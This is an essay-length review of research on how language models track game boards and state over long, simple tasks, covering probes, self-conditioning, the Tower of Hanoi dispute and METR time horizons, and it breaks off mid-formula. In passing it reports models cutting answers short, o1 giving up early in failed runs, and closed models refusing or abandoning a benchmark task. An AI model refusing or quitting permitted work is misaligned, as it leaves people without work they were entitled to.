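Between 2022 and 2024, researchers looked inside small models for a record of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose, so one move can change many squares. The researchers did not tell the model the rules or show it a board.

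After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on the full range of games was still just 0.02%.

Li and colleagues used probes to look for a board inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while reading the game), in this case whether each square is black, white or empty. Their best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Probes of an untrained model misclassified about a quarter of them, so the information came mainly from training. Some probes did worse on squares that had only just changed and on squares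 that had not changed for a long time, as one would expect if the model's record of the board lagged behind the game and slowly faded.

A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The model evidently used its internal board to choose moves.

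The probes that worked were fairly complex. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a much simpler, linear probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reported that seven language models learned the layout of the Othello board.

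Karvonen did similar experiments with the chess models described earlier, which learned from human games. A linear probe of the larger model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a probe of an untrained model. An error rate of 0.4% over 64 squares averages about one wrong square in every four boards, so at least 74% of boards were entirely correct. Some of the errors may have come from the probe rather than the model.

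Karvonen then deleted pieces from the model's internal board. In 5,000 positions, he chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted it from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The share of the model's moves that would be legal without the piece rose from 41% to 92%.

This experiment comes close to reproducing the failure that the lost-board explanation describes, because the model was choosing moves for a board that differed from the real one by a single piece. The share of its moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, so most were still legal even though its internal board was wrong. If large models lose pieces in the same way, a low rate of illegal moves doesn't show that they have the right position. However, the deletions also blurred the positions of other pieces, and Karvonen didn't measure how many of the legal moves were blunders.

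### Correct moves from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that legal moves and accurate probes are too weak as evidence that a model keeps track of the board. They imagined a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random will almost always make a legal move, even though it keeps no record of the board.

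They proposed two stricter tests:

- **Compression:** if two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. In chess, 1.d4 d5 2.c4 and 1.c4 d5 2.d4 reach the same position.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are valid in one state and not the other. These may be several moves long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

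Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is valid | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score | 10% | 50% |
| Share of distinguishing continuations found | 20% | 100% |

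Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained impossible streets, including some that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the map they drew from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's real layout.

A model can fail these tests even if its map is accurate, because the tests count a continuation as rejected if the model gives any step in it a probability below 1%. A model trained on shortest routes might have learned that a turn is possible but still give it a very low probability.

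The detour experiment is harder to dismiss. Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the model's turns with random valid ones and let it continue from there. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of routes would have contained a detour, and the model must have failed on most of those. The random-walk model completed 97% of its routes even when half of its turns were replaced.

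An opponent's strange move in chess is a kind of detour. A model might follow the position accurately through a normal game but lose track of it after a move that strong players never make. This could partly explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did worse on Carlini's puzzles when the earlier moves were absurd. But the model may instead have been imitating weak players, as Carlini suggested. In support of that idea, a probe of Karvonen's model classified 99.4% of games with random openings as games between weak players.

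The findings of Li and Vafa conflict less than they seem to, because the clearest evidence for an internal board comes from a model that also passes Vafa's stricter tests. Vafa and colleagues tested both of Li and colleagues' Othello models. The one trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly after detours. The other, trained on about 110,000 championship games, did badly on both tests and failed immediately after detours. It had also done worse in Li and colleagues' experiments, where 5.2% of its moves were illegal and the probes misidentified at least 9.4% of squares.

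Models trained on expert play can rely on regularities that hold only in expert play. They may track the board well enough in typical games, but not after every legal sequence of moves. Walker and Lyons found a similar pattern in 2026. Their larger models were hard to tell apart on human games but differed on games of random legal moves, even when the random games were no longer than the human ones.

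### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest boards

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, September 2026) gives an unusually clear example of uneven ability. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid until they are in order. Each solution began with the scrambled board, then listed the tiles to move without showing the board again.

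The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random puzzles. One solution took 88 moves, and the model had to keep track of the empty square throughout. If that length is typical, the model made about one fatal error per 130,000 moves, so it tracked the board very well.

Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved. The model made a few unnecessary moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so they didn't come from a random pick among moves with similar probabilities.

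Bhatia attributes this to a lack of easy starting boards in the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random puzzles would probably include none. But every solution in the training data passes through a nearly solved board just before it ends. The model could finish the puzzle from such a board after playing all the earlier moves, but not when given the same board at the start. This is a failure of compression in Vafa and colleagues' sense, because the model treated the same state differently depending on the text before it.

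The model went wrong at the beginning, when the board was written out in its input, so the failure did not come from losing track over a long game. Tracking the board was what the model did best, though someone who saw only the failure might have blamed poor tracking. Because the model was tiny and trained only on this puzzle, the experiment shows that a model can track the board well and still fail, but not that large models do the same.

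### Adding a board-reading network

If language models play badly because they can't read the board, adding a network that reads it well should help. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) took this approach in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Their model, Queen, connects a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. Leela's network processes the position, and added layers let the language model use the result as it writes. Queen has about 4 billion parameters in total.

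Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connecting layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces stood on a given file and which captures were possible. Some questions were about the position up to eight moves later. They then trained Queen to write explanations, and followed this with seven rounds of training on improved versions of its own analysis. It reached an estimated rating of 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to that of a typical grandmaster.

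To see what Leela's network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. The language model's rating was then 514. They ran this test before the seven rounds of further training, so the rating should be compared with 1782, not 2697.

Even that comparison is very rough. The calculation seems to give a rating of 514 to a player that loses all 32 of its games, since another model that lost every game has the same rating. The weakest opponent was rated 1978. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1300 would average only about 0.2 points over the whole match, so a model of that strength could easily have lost every game too.

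The results on 1,000 puzzles are more informative. Before the further training, the model with Leela's network avoided a serious error on the first move in 73.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without it. Leela's network made a large difference, but not necessarily by helping the model track the pieces, because the version without it was given the full position as text and didn't need to reconstruct it from a list of moves.

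Leela's network also does far more than read the board. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives its rating as 2987 when it plays by itself, and its activations contain information about legal moves and tactics. Removing it therefore takes away chess knowledge as well as board reading. A better test would replace it with a network that encodes only where the pieces stand. The weaker version's scores on questions about the board would also help, but Bhaskar and colleagues report those scores only for models with Leela's network.

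In another test, they kept Leela's network but skipped the training with questions about the board. The model then avoided a serious error in only 1.3% of puzzles. Leela's network still provided information about the board, but the language model hadn't learned to use it.

### Blunders with the board in view

Losing track of the position can't fully explain the blunders, because models also make bad moves when the harness shows them the current board. In LLM Chess, for example, o4-mini blundered even though it could retrieve the board on every turn.

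More recently, Bhaskar and colleagues gave three models, set to high reasoning, the FEN of 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a move that lowered its expected win rate by at least 10 points in 11.0% of positions, GPT-5.6 Sol in 13.2% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 26.4%. Many of these errors would count only as inaccuracies in LLM Chess. Newer models probably still make them, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rating on chessbenchllm is only slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

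A model can misread a board it has been shown. In Hu and colleagues' study, models wrongly stated that one side had more than one king. A model can also lose track of the position while looking ahead. To check whether a queen will be safe in three moves, it has to work out a position that doesn't appear in its context. Showing the current board makes this easier because the model starts from the correct position, but it still has to track the moves it is considering.

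Bhaskar and colleagues also asked the models for the best line of play after their chosen move. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without a serious error fell from 89% for the first move to 63% for the whole line. A constant 11% risk of error per move would produce the same drop over just four moves, since 0.89⁴ is about 63%. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model lost track of the position as it looked further ahead.

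## Controlled experiments on long but simple tasks

As a chess game goes on, the positions become less familiar, the record of moves gets longer and the tactics may get harder, so a late blunder could have any of several causes. Researchers can rule some of them out by having a model repeat one easy step many times. If the model is told exactly what to do and the hundredth step is as easy as the first, a rise in errors can't come from bad planning or harder problems.

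### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built a task of this kind to separate planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The words were the plan, and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed.

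Three turns might go like this:

| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | fault | −19 | 65 |
| 3 | brain | −45 | 20 |

Suppose the model answers 66 on the second turn and 21 on the third. Both totals are wrong, so it has failed the task, but it still gets credit for the third step because 66 − 45 is 21. Step accuracy therefore falls only when the model makes a new mistake.

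Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no error so far fell below 50% within 15 turns. If the error rate had been constant, it would have been at least 4.5% per turn, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect start. Step accuracy fell as the runs went on.

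The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

Some of the errors were in formatting rather than arithmetic. About a tenth of the answers broke the format rules. Qwen3-8B broke them more often because it wrote sums such as "39 + 51 = 90", in effect showing its working, where only the total was allowed. Sinha and colleagues marked these answers wrong.

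### Planting errors in the history

Step accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that either all of them were correct or a chosen share was wrong, then measured step accuracy on turn 100. When the history was fully correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. All the histories were equally long, so any further decline in those with errors must come from the errors.

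Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on turn 1 even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in that history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too made more errors when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and larger models are better at following examples.

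Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier totals, which suggests that they recalculated the total from all the words. A model that does this can't be misled by a wrong earlier total, but the method works only if the original information is still available.

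Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step still self-conditioned when Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the models' earlier working. The Qwen3 thinking models didn't self-condition, but they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the harness also deleted their old working after each turn. The experiment can't show which of these differences protected them.

### Attempts to fix it

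Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context included only the most recent turns, and shorter histories worked better. Old turns are easy to delete when the latest total contains everything the model needs. But deleting them doesn't help in every task, since o4-mini blundered less in LLM Chess when it was given the earlier moves.

Telling models to check their previous answer helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks made them run out of context sooner. It made little difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

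Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3 12B answer repeatedly, using as many tokens as it would have used to write out its working, and took the most common answer. This helped only slightly, far less than writing out the working.

Writing out their working also let models add up many more words in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably manage more than six. GPT-5, using working, could add up 2,176 words correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error per 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one per 540. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably do more.

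A model can add numbers in any order, so these figures may overstate how long a chain of dependent steps it can follow. Sinha and colleagues therefore also had models multiply 2×2 matrices, where the order matters. Written working again made a large difference, and without it the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

### Exposure bias and reinforcement learning

Self-conditioning resembles an older idea called exposure bias. A language model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text. If it predicts the wrong token, it still makes its next prediction from the correct text. When the model writes its own text, it must continue from its own mistakes, which it has had little practice doing.

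Exposure bias and self-conditioning explain later errors slightly differently. Exposure bias implies that a mistake puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, while self-conditioning implies that the model continues the pattern of its mistakes. The experiment with planted errors shows that mistakes in the history make later mistakes more likely, but it can't fully separate the two explanations.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results rather than for matching a text, might help with both. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015, as Sinha and colleagues note. The model practices on its own output, including its mistakes. An attempt earns a reward if the model notices and fixes an error, but usually not if it builds on the error. The training also reduces the incentive to produce whatever text is most likely to come next.

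Training models on errors they didn't make themselves seems to work less well. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize and correct artificial errors inserted into chains of reasoning. This didn't significantly improve performance even on simple tasks. The models had trouble with their own errors, which differed from the artificial ones, and they often repeated an error even after noticing it. These results fit the idea that models need to practice recovering from their own errors.

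A model can still reach the right answer after an error in its reasoning. In an experiment described in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers took questions a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The model corrected the error 27% of the time and reached the right answer without mentioning it 45% of the time. The error led to a wrong answer in the remaining 28%. A simpler classification of the same results put that last figure at 43%, so the exact rates are uncertain.

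### Accuracy that falls faster than expected

Self-conditioning is one reason the constant-error baseline can fail. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the baseline directly by varying the length of three repetitive tasks. In the simplest, the model replaced every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In the other two, it added long numbers or multiplied strings of symbols used in quantum physics. The study tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models without tools, though not every model on every task.

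If the error rate per symbol were constant, doubling the length of a string would square the chance of getting it all right. Accuracy fell faster than this on all 19 combinations of model and task setting. Hou and colleagues described the decline with the formula

Chance of a perfect answer = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the error rate for a very short string and α measures how quickly the error rate grows with length. If α is 1, the error rate is constant.

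A small increase in α greatly reduces the chance of a perfect answer on long tasks. If β₀ is 0.001 and α is 1.02, that chance is about 88% at a length of 50, 49% at 100 and 6% at 150. If the error rate were constant and gave the same 88% at a length of 50, the chance would be about 77% at 100 and 67% at 150. A model can therefore seem reliable on short tasks and fail suddenly on longer ones, even though the rule is the same.

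The length at which models got half the answers right ranged from 7 to 344, far below their context limits. Three other formulas fitted the curves about as well, so the data show that the error rate rises with length but not exactly how. Because Hou and colleagues graded whole answers, the data also don't show whether errors become more common towards the end of an answer. Errors might instead be more likely throughout a long string than in a short one.

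Gemini 2.5 Pro handled longer strings on the quantum task when it split them into parts. Without splitting, it got half the answers right at a length of about 80. That length rose to 136 when it handled each string in two parts and then joined the results, and to 155 with three parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less by the same measure because it often made mistakes when joining the parts.

### Steps that only look equally easy

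Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, graded the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead of copying and adding.

The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. Accuracy in copying and adding stayed about the same, though Serval's results don't rule out a modest decline. Recognizing duplicates became much less reliable. The risk of a first such error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

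This rise probably happened because the task became harder, even though the instruction stayed the same, rather than because the model got worse at it. A code could reappear 150 or 300 steps later only once the run was long enough, and these distant duplicates were harder to catch. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. False alarms also rose from 1 to 39 among similar numbers of new codes, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse them with. Someone who saw only the overall error rate could easily mistake these effects for fatigue or self-conditioning.

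Self-conditioning may still have played a part. Serval tested for it by counting only steps with no earlier error of any kind, and the risk of error still rose after step 200. But only five late errors remained in each of two sets of runs, so this is weak evidence against it.

The counter had been perfect, but it went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval added irrelevant text before every record. Accuracy at copying and adding changed little. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's past counter values. In every run, the model continued from the wrong number but still added one correctly each time, so this isn't self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' sense. It is closer to a false goal preserved in a summary, as in *Pokémon*.

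Reminding the model of the correct value before every record corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs. When the irrelevant text was also present, a single reminder had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs. The reminders came from a program with access to the correct value, which a real harness may not have.

### Staying consistent but wrong

A long task doesn't always need a long context, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*. A harness can summarize or discard earlier steps, as the one for *Pokémon* did. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) tested what happens when the input and output both keep growing. Their models worked through long documents, doing sums, sorting lists of identifiers, looking up words or rearranging tables. All the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and all ran with reasoning turned off except one,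 which used its lowest reasoning setting.

Average accuracy fell by 62.8% as documents grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting input and output together. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but its share of correct records still fell from 91% to 55%. At the longest length, it got every record right in only 41 of 240 documents. It was 96% accurate on sums but only 26% accurate on tables.

Willette and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers were at least consistent with the instructions. In the sorting task, for example, a model might correctly sort the wrong list. Outputs stayed consistent with the instructions for longer than they stayed correct. Willette and colleagues concluded that the models understood the task but read the wrong part of the context.

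One weakness of this comparison is that it used lists without line numbers and matched answers to questions by their order. If a model skipped one line and then did everything right, all its later answers would count as wrong but consistent. The gap may reflect a few skipped lines rather than constant misreading. Losing one's place is still a serious error, but it is a single error that affects every later answer. Removing the line numbers reduced accuracy on the longest documents by 64% for sorting and 66% for looking up words, so many models evidently relied on the numbers to keep their place.

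### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long, simple tasks concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule gives every move of the shortest solution, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8.

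In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, but models began to fail at around 8 disks and never succeeded with many more. They also wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

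In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Some models had written that they were cutting the list of moves short to keep the answer from getting too long. In a small trial, Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution in the larger versions Shojaee and colleagues used.

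Length limits can't explain all the Hanoi failures. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 8-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, while Claude could write 64,000. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still had trouble at around 8 disks.

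Sinha and colleagues argued that the models had failed at execution, not reasoning. The models seemed to have the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues' own results support this view, because the models failed at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution method. Finding the method therefore can't have been the main obstacle. A model that can write a correct program also has the method, but it may still fail to carry out hundreds of moves by itself.

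A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. If the risk per move were always the same, the number of disks shouldn't affect when the first mistake happens. The models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, which might explain the earlier failures, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't test this.

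The river puzzle shows that a longer solution isn't always harder to find. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Their system, MAKER, made a new call to the model for every move. Each call contained the general method, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

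MAKER collected several answers at each step and accepted one when it had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs of confusion. About one in 1,000 short answers contained an error, compared with about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that the right one wins by k votes is

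1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Without voting, the chance would be effectively zero. The calculation assumes votes are independent. They mostly seemed to be, since two runs on the same 10,000 sample steps never failed on the same step. However, one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of votes.

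Voting probably worked better here than in Sinha and colleagues' experiment because each answer was already very likely to be right and was based on a correct position. Voting can't help much if the model usually gets a step wrong, or if all the votes are based on the same misleading history.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for single moves hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that the moves themselves don't get harder, and that the difficulty comes from making many of them in one answer. But in MAKER, the prompt supplied the method, and a program stored the position, counted the votes and determined when to continue, so the result doesn't show that a model can manage a long task alone. In chess, no short rule gives the best move, so voters could easily agree on a blunder.

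### When the model has to plan

Most practical tasks don't come with a complete plan. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,100 runs in which agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models used websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks, and measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it. A task that needed 8 actions therefore counted as short even if an agent took 50 actions and failed.

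The HORIZON benchmark sorts failures into seven categories, such as misreading an instruction, making a false assumption or building on an earlier error. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a condition set at the start, came to dominate as tasks got longer. But the longer tasks often had more conditions and subgoals, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. A language model assigned the categories. Its labels closely matched those of human experts on 40 runs (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the experts agreed less with one another (0.61), so the boundaries between categories are somewhat uncertain.

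Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three other agent benchmarks by searching for notes saying that an agent had kept repeating a mistake. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks questions that require research, 33% on the shopping simulation WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective in these tasks. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach, not because the mistake is in its context.

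As in the simulated businesses, an error doesn't necessarily end a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which long-run survival depends mainly on how often an agent detects its errors and recovers from them.

Recovery is easier when something reveals the error. *ASIWorld* (2026) reports that most agents in its survival game eventually recovered from explicit error messages but tended to forget details when nothing prompted them. A legal blunder in chess produces no error message, so a player has to notice it unaided.

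### Current reasoning models

The newest reasoning models also lose accuracy as tasks get longer, though the evidence comes from less simple tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event physically sets off the next. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as much with 13 stages as with few. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the harness affects how long a chain a model can handle.

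Errors rose at a faster-than-constant rate in GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are reasoning models but date from 2025. Serval's results and those of Willette and colleagues come from models with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Willette and colleagues left out closed models because those models often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification.

It is less clear whether current models self-condition. The Qwen3 thinking models did not in one task, but *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers could lead several models into mistakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on spatial problems after two earlier errors had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on the same problems without them. The errors therefore changed which problems it tended to solve, but the correlation doesn't show how much its overall accuracy fell.

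Newer models can also fail at tasks that look trivial. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) summarizes a test by Guo and colleagues in which frontier models copied random strings almost perfectly but had trouble with long runs of a single character. Asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. Unlike a random string, which may look harder to a person, a run of identical characters has no landmarks to show how far the copying has got.

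Models can do exact work over many steps if they have suitable help. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes computing an MD5 hash through 196 dependent tool calls. One wrong bit in this calculation normally ruins the result. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by repeating individual operations and comparing the answers, much as Meyerson and colleagues did with the Tower of Hanoi.

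## What success rates on tasks of different lengths reveal

Fixing a bug, unlike keeping a running total, has no exact number of steps, so for realistic work researchers compare how often models succeed at short tasks and at long ones. They use survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live and machines last, to test whether the hazard rate, the risk of failing next after succeeding so far, changes as a task goes on. We should expect late blunders if the rate rises, but be surprised by them if it falls, because a model that has worked well for an hour has then probably passed the riskiest part of the task.

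### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, took people a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats took about an hour, and making a financial program 30 times faster took eight hours.

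Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

Success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

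The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were 4 to 6 times shorter than those they completed half the time. A model that completed half of the tasks that take people two hours would therefore complete 80% of those that take people about 20 to 30 minutes.

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work unattended. An "hour" below therefore means an hour of human work, which might take a model 10 actions or 200. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

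Horizons have grown quickly since 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

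The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. No variation in that analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

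The gap between the 80% and 50% horizons matters more for understanding hazards than either number alone. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and the gap is proportionally the same as before, its 80% horizon is only about 7 to 10 hours.

### A half-life for AI agents

To explain the gap, Toby Ord of Oxford University suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This is the constant-error baseline with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so a model with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

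A constant hazard rate also fixes the ratio between the two horizons:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, a model with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of completing all three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

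But Kwa and colleagues reported a range of 4 to 6 times shorter, which corresponds to ratios between 0.17 and 0.25, all below the prediction. Noise could still explain some of this gap, because every model attempted the same tasks, and an unusual set of tasks would push all the estimates in the same direction.

Ord thought a constant hazard rate would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that models are bad at recovering from mistakes. The transcripts that Kwa and colleagues read suggest that models were already getting better at recovering. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed runs, while the newer o1 did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs.

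A constant hazard rate didn't fit people's results at all. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4% success. Ord gave the prediction as 6.25%, which understates the discrepancy.

### Hazard rates that seem to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when a hazard rate changes over time:

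Success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k)

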